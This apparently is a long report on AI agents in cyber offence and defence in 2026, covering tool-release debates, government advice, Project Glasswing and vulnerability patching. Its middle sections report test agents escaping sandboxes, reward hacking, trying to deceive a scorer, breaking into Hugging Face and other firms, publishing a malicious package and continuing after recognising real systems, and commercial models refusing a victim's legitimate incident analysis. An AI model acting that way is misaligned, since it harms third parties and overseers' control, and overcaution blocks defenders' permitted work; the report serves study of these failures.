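Happe and colleagues argue that the old case for releasing security tools with dangerous uses does not simply carry over to agents, because earlier tools had at least one firm limit. Metasploit offered only a fixed collection of exploits, and a fuzzer produces crashes rather than break-ins. With an agent, there is no clear limit on the actions, the consequences or the skill of the user.

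The main argument for publishing is cost. A small hospital or town council that cannot afford a penetration test could run a free AI agent on its own network. Publication also lets defenders study how the tool behaves. If only a few companies control such tools, they can refuse access to legitimate users. Most of the companies whose models can do this work are American or Chinese. Governments have also regulated such tools badly before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries, added intrusion software to its controls. Researchers and companies objected that the rules obstructed routine work such as reporting flaws across borders. The US declined to implement them as written, and the countries later narrowed them.

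One argument against publication, from Happe and colleagues, is that attackers benefit first. An attacker can use a new agent on the day it comes out, while an organisation has to schedule the test, understand the results and repair what it finds. Researchers have often defended releasing their agents by saying the agents were too weak for real attacks, but that defence fails if a better model can make the same agent strong a year later. Requiring a person to approve each dangerous step protects an honest tester from accidents but does not stop a criminal, who will just approve the attack.

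The developer's share of the blame is harder to judge. Happe and colleagues think it is problematic to blame a developer who builds in good safeguards if a user later connects a model that gets around them in a way nobody could have predicted. Autumn-27 has a weaker excuse, because misuse of ARTEX was foreseeable even if the particular victims were not. By July 2026 Anthropic had described the GTG-1002 campaign in detail, and in 2025 attackers on criminal forums had claimed to be using HexStrike AI, another free tool, against newly published flaws.

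Withholding ARTEX would probably have helped less than its record suggests, because attackers had several alternatives. The strongest remaining argument for withholding such a tool is that a well-built free one saves each attacker the work of building their own. Happe and colleagues favour discussing proportionate limits on access until defenders are better prepared or reliable technical controls exist. Such limits would have to cover models as well as scaffolds, and would do little about models that anyone can already download.

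### Countershift and CISA's advice

On November 30, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned about ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI, HexStrike and two similar tools, PentAGI and Cairn. It had dealt with many incidents involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes that CISA did not say how many incidents there were or name the agencies affected. According to CISA, the tools let attackers work faster, attack more targets and use a wider variety of routes, but the attackers' methods and the flaws they target stay the same.

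Most of CISA's advice is therefore familiar. The agency recommends connecting fewer systems to the internet, installing the most urgent patches first, using login methods that phishing cannot defeat, giving each account only the rights it needs, and dividing networks into segments. It also recommends keeping logs where an intruder cannot alter them and watching for sudden bursts of activity. The June contests between attacking and defending agents support the advice to divide networks.

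The FBI began a 90-day campaign called Countershift on the same day. It involves all 55 of the bureau's field offices and serves organisations from the largest companies to county governments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* (2026). MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign* lists its six topics. Two directly address attacks like the one on ConnectWise, advising organisations to know what the keys used by their software can open and how to disable them, and to decide in advance who may act in an emergency. The others cover checking software updates, limiting what an organisation's own AI tools can do, verifying people's identities, and keeping essential services going during an attack.

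In a further notice on December 5, the FBI went beyond calling for faster decisions by staff and said organisations should revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, with people reviewing the response afterwards. This is sensible when an intrusion takes minutes, but a false alarm could interrupt a company's work before anyone has looked at it. Roth would rather leave attackers less to find by removing every feature, connection and long-lived password that nobody can justify keeping.

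Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre recommends decoys, because agents that act quickly rather than stealthily are likely to touch them. Decoys worked for Amazon, as they had in AgentCyberRange. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that decoys will have to change as the agents do. After a private briefing with more than 800 heads of security, the Alliance concluded that the hardest problems are organisational, such as response teams set up to handle one incident at a time and purchasing rules that prevent companies from adopting a new defence within a month.

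### The outages of November 2026

A run of technology failures in the US made some people suspect a hidden attack. Microsoft's email went down on November 12, and the next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for four and a half hours. United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) had problems over the following days. Senator Josh Hawley said that if this was a coincidence, it was the greatest in history, according to Khaleej Times' *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026).

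No public evidence ties these failures to attacks by AI agents. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) gives unrelated causes for the two largest. A software defect that Microsoft had introduced in July made its network servers fail under heavy traffic while about 14 percent of their capacity was already out of use. At the FAA, a flood of connection attempts overwhelmed old telecommunications equipment. Investigators traced the flood to two sites, and a contractor had been installing a router at one of them. Apple blamed an internal update. The Microsoft and FAA findings are preliminary, and the organisations were explaining their own failures, but their explanations are specific and differ from one another.

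AI did contribute indirectly to the NSA's outage, according to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He attributed the outage to installing patches for a flaw that researchers had found with AI in the programming language PHP.

Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* cites a New York Times report that officials increasingly suspect Chinese-linked hackers of using ARTEX to break into an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database of warrants and background checks, and the Agriculture Department. The agencies have not publicly confirmed this, and China denies it. The strongest link between ARTEX and a service interruption is still the one at ConnectWise, which shut down Cloud Backup and two other services as a precaution and took days to restore them.

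## OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to attack the company, whereas people chose the targets in the campaigns run through Claude Code and ARTEX.

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, the test in which a model has to turn known flaws into working exploits. In its first public account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) explains that it wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them with fewer trained refusals and without the classifiers that block dangerous requests from customers. Most of the agents' activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. Other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released the same month.

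### From the test to Hugging Face's servers

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but on July 8 they gained access by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the service that supplied their software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might store material about the test. On July 10, one agent found login tokens for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset. The next day, another uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers reveal internal credentials, and agents were soon running their own commands on that server.

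According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, the agents went from one of these machines to administrator rights over several groups of them in less than 13 hours. By July 13 they had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed one private repository, but the change never reached any released software.

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took from July 9 to 13. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with ExploitGym or a related test, CyberGym. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) adds that most of the actions failed. A Hugging Face employee noticed that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they requested only a simulation. The agents also used four accounts on other services,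 two of them to support the attack.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI of unusual activity in its research network, where agents in other test runs were taking over machines. Those agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for security software. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the earlier agents had saved, and Hugging Face recognised two of them as credentials it had already replaced. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until July 20, a week after the attack ended, and it found out only because other agents had attacked OpenAI too. It publicly admitted its models' part on July 21.

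OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On June 27, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On July 5, after an outage, OpenAI discovered that someone had taken control of the package service. It rebuilt the service, closed the known routes and resumed cyber tests on July 7. Within a day or so, agents used other flaws to reach the internet again.

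### An attack without an attacker

The safeguards that companies use against criminals and spies would not have helped here. Anthropic could ban GTG-1002's accounts, but in this case the user was OpenAI itself, which had reduced the safeguards on purpose. It was running a safety test to find out what protection its models would need before release.

The choice of target was unusual too. *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents*, in Infosecurity Magazine, describes Hugging Face as mainly a shortcut for the agents. Companies usually judge their risk by asking who would want their money or secrets. Asking that would not have led Hugging Face to expect an attack by agents that a customer was testing.

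Legal responsibility for such an attack is also unclear. Schneier (2026) asks in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compares the case to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and led to the conviction of its author, Robert Morris, under the same law. But Morris released the worm deliberately, whereas OpenAI had tried to contain its agents, so a prosecutor would find it easier to show that OpenAI was careless than that it intended a break-in.

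### A failure of aims or of security

Some researchers see the incident mainly as a problem with the models' aims. OpenAI's technical report calls the behaviour misaligned and describes it as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model in OpenAI's tests had solved despite many attempts, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 make up 22 percent of all the tasks but 93 percent of those the agents discussed with one another. Agents that could not solve a task seldom gave up and often turned to forbidden methods.

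Training had encouraged this. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a way to open the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI later reviewed its records and found that both this kind of cheating and probing of the surrounding computer systems had increased during the training runs that contributed to the incident.

At first, both companies thought the agents had wanted to steal the test's solutions. The independent research groups METR and Redwood Research disagreed after studying about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the agents could already produce the answer to any task without solving it properly, but expected the automatic scorer to notice. About 700 of them joined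 the attack, mostly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The transcripts are better evidence of motive than Hugging Face's logs, which only record what the agents did. The agents' conduct also looks worse on this account, because they were trying to deceive the scorer as well as take a shortcut.

But the agents stayed focused on the test they had been given, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) points out. The simulated commands also suggest that the agents were not trying to cause damage. Forlini notes that OpenAI's technical report omits its instructions to the agents, so outsiders cannot judge how clearly OpenAI had told them what was off limits.

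The other reading is that ordinary security failed. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* treats only the attacker's speed and autonomy as new. Its lessons are old ones, such as isolating any system that runs untrusted code and watching credentials closely. Plenty of evidence supports this view. Many of OpenAI's test environments shared one credential, staff let a suspicious run continue, and Hugging Face's servers could be made to run code hidden in a dataset. OpenAI also found that its models attacked the surrounding systems over 100 times less often when they ran with the software and instructions that customers get. It says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI based both findings on its own tests, which it ran once it knew what to look for.

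Poor security let the agents get out, but it doesn't explain why they tried. Better isolation would probably have stopped this attack. It is less certain to stop the next one, because after OpenAI closed one set of routes in early July, the agents soon found others. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also think that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

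### A defender locked out by safeguards

A language model that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts exposed the attack by finding links between them, but more slowly than it should have. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that the system did not mark the alerts as urgent enough, so nobody understood the full extent of the attack while it was under way. The agents did much of their work over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its system to call someone within minutes of a serious alert, on any day of the week.

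Hugging Face then used its own AI agents to work out what OpenAI's agents had done. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company gave them the record of more than 17,000 events, and they rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. This took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally have expected.

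Hugging Face's first attempt had failed because the work required sending a model large numbers of real attack commands and exploits, which the safeguards on the commercial models blocked. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the attackers' data, including stolen credentials, inside the company.

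The safeguards had therefore obstructed the victim without slowing the attackers, whose models were running with reduced safeguards. The refusals are understandable, because a criminal who wants to repair a broken exploit might send a model much the same text as an investigator who wants to understand it. A classifier that checks only the text will block both or allow both. Tiered access, which gives vetted users capabilities that are withheld from the public, is a better solution. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for defenders, but a company in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply.

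Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before they need it, though it does not conclude that hosted models should have no safeguards. This advice suits a company with AI engineers and suitable computers, but a small hospital or town council may have neither, so a hosted model's refusal could delay them much longer. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, said in November that the qualities that make open models useful to defenders can also help attackers.

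### The incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that Claude had broken into three real organisations over the course of six runs. The runs took place in or through test environments supplied by Irregular. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet open, so Claude reached it without breaking out of the environments. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

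In four of the runs, Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. It attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows. Each time, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library of software for the Python language. It needed an email address to open an account there, and tried to raise money for a phone number so that it could register the address. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet. But it then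 concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026.

In the last case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as unrelated to the test.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' aims. That is fair where Claude believed what it had been told, but it does not excuse Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the system was real. Only the newest of the three models stopped by itself, which Anthropic treats as a hopeful sign rather than a finding because each model faced a different situation. The two victims Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the break-ins, even though Claude had used only basic techniques.

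A week later, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that an incident had occurred. Irregular had run this test too, and said the cause was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as in Anthropic's case, according to The News. *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (eSecurity Planet) reports that Meta has not named the company or said whether the model exposed any data.

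### Changes to testing

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It promised continuous monitoring of test runs and stricter checks on contractors, and it began talks with METR about an outside review. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had specified which systems were part of the exercise. Irregular said it would publish guidance on running such tests safely.

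By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all work with the research model and the models derived from it. It now runs risky tests in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, so a single flaw should no longer let an agent escape. It has also extended automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning to the training and testing of its frontier models. If staff receive a severe alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the run.

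California sued OpenAI on November 16, and the European Commission has also taken up the matter. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. The figure counts losses of control rather than successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

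The state says that on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped during a training run and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, whereas it had taken more than a week to discover its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face. But nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before anyone stepped in.

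## Project Glasswing and the use of AI to find and repair flaws

OpenAI's agents used unrepaired flaws to reach the internet and, from there, Hugging Face. Three months earlier, in April 2026, Anthropic had started Project Glasswing to help repair important software before attackers could search it for flaws with models as strong as Mythos Preview. The project gave a limited group of companies and open-source developers early access to the model, to use on their own code and on the shared code that most software depends on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argues that such abilities will soon spread, perhaps to people who are not committed to using them safely.

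### Who takes part and what they have found

The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. In June it invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) says the newcomers include power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also joined.

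Anthropic published a progress report in May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and repaired 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6.

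By October the total was far larger. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were rated high or critical. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) explains that the partners' figure comes from a survey that produced only 33 reports, and the organisations classified their findings in different ways. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times greater, but this is a guess about partners who did not reply, and those with the most to report may have been the most likely to reply.

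Much less is known about repairs. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports over 9,300 patches, but fewer than half of the survey's respondents said how many flaws they had patched. The share of flaws that partners had repaired could therefore be a good deal higher than the figure of about 7 percent obtained by dividing the reported patches by the number of flaws. The open-source figures are better because Anthropic publishes a count for each stage of the work.

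### From discovery to an installed patch

One of the most serious open-source findings was a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an exploit that forged certificates, which would let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. A program can check this kind of exploit by testing whether the library accepts a forged certificate. The finding is still only a candidate.

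One of six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic itself, then reproduces the flaw and rates its severity again. In the April sample, the reviewers usually gave the same rating as the model and were within one level of it in 98 percent of cases, according to Carlini and colleagues. If the flaw is real, the reviewers check whether somebody has already fixed it and write a report for the maintainers.

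Anthropic sends this report to the maintainers privately. Under its coordinated disclosure policy, they normally have 90 days before it publishes the details. If they release a patch sooner, Anthropic publishes about 45 days after the release, so that users have time to install it. Anthropic said in May that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That figure excludes flaws still waiting for a patch, so the true average is probably longer.

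The maintainers of wolfSSL have released a repaired version. But a router or camera that contains the library stays vulnerable until its manufacturer includes the new version in an update and the owner installs it. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a repair, and nobody publishes a count of installations.

The dashboard kept by Anthropic gives these totals for open-source software on November 2, 2026:

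| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The longest queue is for human review, with at least 28,000 candidates that have neither had an outside review nor gone to a maintainer. Confirmed flaws may also wait, since the firms have confirmed more than three times as many as Anthropic has reported by this route. Some of the unreported flaws were already known or not worth fixing, but Anthropic says it has lacked the capacity to report many others. Maintainers have patched about 12 percent of what they received.

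The 629 patches amount to 1.7 percent of the candidates. That share has barely risen from under 1 percent in April because Claude kept adding candidates faster than people could work through them.

Companies that repair their own code can work much faster than open-source maintainers. Kumari reports in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that Google had repaired 62 flaws that an internal Claude model found in Chrome by the time version 156 came out. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning a company's own programs, used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. These companies employ the people who make the repairs, whereas many open-source maintainers are volunteers. The companies also do not have to report a flaw to anyone outside before repairing it.

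### What maintainers say about the load

Before good AI reports arrived, maintainers had to deal with many bad ones. Daniel Stenberg, curl's creator, estimated that fewer than 5 percent of the security reports the project received in 2025 were legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). He wrote of "a serious mental toll" and closed the programme that paid people for finding flaws. After a month he accepted reports again through HackerOne, but without payment, to give people less reason to submit whatever a chatbot produced.

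Evaluating a vulnerability report takes hours to days, according to *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) from CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software. If each report takes four hours and one in twenty describes a real flaw, a maintainer spends 80 hours, or two working weeks, for every real flaw found. Maintainers can't safely ignore the reports, because some now describe dangerous flaws.

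Better reports waste less of a maintainer's time but leave more repairs to make. The Atlantic Council notes that curl's rate of security reports doubled in a year. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need time to design patches.

In October, Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's reports to projects that ask for them, with no human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company's capacity to validate findings had become the bottleneck. Unreviewed reports do not start the 90-day clock. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that, in a test of an early version, penetration testers checked 97 findings rated high or critical. They judged 85 fit to disclose, 11 real but duplicates of other findings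 or known issues, and one invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation called Anthropic's reports "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". He especially valued those with a working exploit, since an engineer can verify them at once.

Curl's experience was much worse. It received 45 reports, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) states that, of the 34 reports curl had published, it had judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and not yet assessed nine.

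Part of the difference comes from who decides what counts as a vulnerability. CNCF gives the example of a program that only an administrator can run. A report that a bug lets the program's user do something requiring an administrator's rights may be accurate, but the user gains nothing because an administrator already has those rights. Anthropic admits that its scanner can get a project's assumptions about such things wrong. The 97 findings were also ones the model considered severe, and several AI tools had already checked curl. Even so, curl's figures are a reason for caution about the 3,225 findings that Anthropic reported directly. The 94.2 percent confirmation rate comes from findings that outside firms reviewed, and nobody knows whether it holds for the rest.

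### How much Glasswing has achieved

By the time Anthropic published its May figures, it had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found it odd that almost nothing had been patched and objected that Anthropic withheld the details. Anthropic had already given two reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the reports were less than 90 days old, and some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it. The first reason has become weaker as the reports have aged.

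Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers exploit, goes further and calls the results "a staggering failure". Garrity counted 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in September, while the number of findings had grown by almost 12,000. The dashboard's figure of 629 is nearly three times as high, but repairs are far behind discoveries by either count. Garrity also searched public records and found 442 flaws discovered by someone at Anthropic that have a number in the public catalogue, so the ledger evidently misses many of them.

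Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of its own findings, so Garrity seems to misread the ledger's 1,650 or so duplicates as a sign that other people find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. The concern is still sound. In June, VulnCheck noted several flaws that had been patched before Anthropic reported them, and AISLE had found and fixed one in OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. While a report waits, an attacker could find the flaw as easily as AISLE did.

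VulnCheck knows of only two of the 442 flaws being exploited in real attacks. Garrity takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but it is weak evidence, because a defensive programme succeeds when nobody exploits the flaws it reports, and maintainers have had a chance to repair most of the 442. The number also does not measure what attackers could do with the thousands of flaws that remain private.

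Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough, because verifying and repairing flaws had not become easier as quickly as finding them.

### Systems that also write the repair

Other developers have tried to automate the repair itself. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest DARPA started in 2023, a working patch earned more points than finding a flaw. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems had to work without human help on real open-source programs into which the organisers had inserted flaws. The winner, Team Atlanta, combined fuzzing and other traditional analysis with language models, which suggested inputs to try and wrote the patches.

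Together the seven systems found 54 of the inserted flaws and patched 43. DARPA reported that they took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and cost about $152 per task. The systems also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not inserted, and produced patches for 11 of them.

The contest's result differs from Glasswing's 12 percent partly because of who has to accept the patch. In the contest, a program accepted or rejected each patch within minutes, whereas an open-source maintainer has to understand the change, agree with it and maintain it for years. Writing the patch is therefore probably a smaller obstacle than the contest's design suggests, and writing patches faster will not remove the queue if each one still needs as much of a volunteer's attention.

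Google divides the work between two systems. Big Sleep, from Google DeepMind and the company's Project Zero security team, looks for flaws with the tools a human researcher would use, including a code browser and a debugger. In 2024 it found a memory flaw in SQLite, and the developers repaired the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release. In August 2025 Google published a list of Big Sleep's first 20 findings, in programs such as FFmpeg and the image library ImageMagick. Big Sleep found and reproduced each flaw by itself, and a person checked each report before it went out.

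CodeMender, which Google DeepMind announced in October 2025, writes patches. It uses a debugger and other analysis tools to trace a crash to its cause, because the faulty line is often far from the place where the program fails. One agent proposes a change, and another compares the old and new code for damage. If it finds any, the first agent tries again. In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 repairs to open-source projects, some with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. Human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it.

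CodeMender can also rewrite code to rule out a whole type of mistake. Google had it add annotations to libwebp, a widely used image library, that make the compiler insert checks on the size of each memory area. A program that tries to write past the end of an area then stops before an attacker can take control. Attackers used an overflow in libwebp against iPhones in 2023, and Google says they could not have exploited it if these checks had been in place. One such change can save maintainers from reading dozens of separate reports.

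### How a patch can fail

To test a patch, developers first run the proof of concept, the input that crashed the old version, which must not crash the new one. The program must also still pass its existing tests. Developers usually add a regression test, which fails on the old code and passes on the new, to catch the flaw if someone reintroduces it by accident. They may also run a fuzzer on the changed code and compare how both versions handle ordinary inputs.

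A patch can pass the first of these checks and still be too narrow. In the FFmpeg flaw, the program treated an empty position to the left of a block as a real neighbour. If an agent added a check only for the left edge of the picture, the attacker's video would no longer crash FFmpeg. But if the code that looks at the block above makes the same comparison, a slightly different video would still crash it. Similarly, a patch for the online shop could protect the page that displays an invoice but not the one that downloads it. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* describes how the company's patching tool tries to avoid this by searching for other places with the same mistake before it proposes a small change and a regression test for a person to review.

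Patches can also be too broad. An agent could stop the attack on FFmpeg by rejecting every video frame with more than one slice, but this would also reject many normal videos. The existing tests would catch the mistake only if they included a normal video with multi-slice frames. An agent that works until the tests pass may break behaviour that no test covers, so its patches are safest in projects with thorough tests. Smaller projects need the most help but often have few tests.

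Human review remains the main protection against both kinds of failure. A reviewer can ask why the program made the comparison and whether the right repair is to limit the number of slices.

### Finding weaknesses before anyone depends on them

SQLite's developers could repair the first flaw Big Sleep found in a day because no released version contained it. Repairing a flaw in wolfSSL is harder because it involves the makers and owners of many devices. Flaws are easiest to deal with when they are found in a design before anyone uses it, and the best example so far is the signature scheme HAWK.

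Digital signatures let a computer verify who issued a file or message. A large quantum computer could forge the ones in common use, so the US is selecting new standards that should resist it. One candidate, HAWK, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

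Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits therefore reduces the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. No one had to replace any devices, because no one had deployed it. If HAWK had become a standard, the same discovery could have started years of replacement work, and attackers could have forged signatures in the meantime.

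This use of AI also avoids Glasswing's queue, because it produces one important result for a small group of experts who are waiting for it. It helps only with new designs, though, and most of the software people rely on is already installed.

### Detecting and answering attacks

Some flaws will stay open whatever the maintainers do, so defenders also use AI to notice attacks and respond to them. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, lists these defensive uses of AI: making systems harder to attack, detecting and investigating attacks, and responding to them automatically.

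Real attacks are hard to detect because they are rare. Suppose a company's security tools raise 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them caused by an intruder. A model that recognises 99 percent of the real alerts and wrongly passes on 1 percent of the harmless ones will reduce the 10,000 alerts to about 110, but about 100 of those will still be false alarms. A model can improve on this by investigating alerts before passing them on. For example, it can check whether an employee who logged in from a new country had booked a trip, or whether three minor alerts concern the same stolen password. Hugging Face's system found the July attack by making such links.

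AI can also help prevent fraud that involves no software flaw. At one Glasswing bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Anthropic does not say what the model noticed or whether the bank's existing checks would have caught the fraud, so the case is little more than an illustration.

Automated response saves the most time and carries the most risk. Some defending agents in the June contests harmed their own side by mistake. Disconnecting one laptop or cancelling a login is easy to undo, so a company can let an agent do it at once and have a person review it afterwards. Shutting down a payment system or changing the firewall for a whole site is harder to undo.

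### Who gets the strongest models

Early access favoured large firms. Apple, Google and Microsoft already employed some of the best security teams, and in April they got a tool that a small software company or a hospital could not buy. Their products became safer while smaller competitors waited for access. Anthropic also chose the members, which gave one company a good deal of influence over whose software got repaired first.

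Anthropic argues that a flaw repaired in Windows, Chrome or Linux protects everyone who uses them, including small organisations, and that a wider release would have helped attackers too. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the restricted release as a way to give defenders time before similar models became generally available. This is a good argument for starting with the makers of widely used software, but that approach does less to protect a town council whose website runs on a program that nobody in the first group maintains.

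In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. In October it widened access by merging Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels. Defense Access covers work such as investigating incidents and confirming flaws, and is open to smaller security firms, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration tests. Specialized Access is for organisations that may test systems such as power grids. Existing Glasswing members received this level, and Anthropic reviews new applicants together with the US government.

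Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks, with 50 attempts at each level of access. Without special access, the safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model succeeded 34 times, about as often as with no safeguards. Because the test consists of attacks, Anthropic intended the safeguards to block most attempts under Defense Access.

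Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. A freelance penetration tester therefore has a weaker tool than a large consultancy doing the same work. For most small maintainers, lack of time is a bigger problem than lack of permission. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so it excludes the projects furthest behind.

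## PHP2Shell and the race between repair and attack

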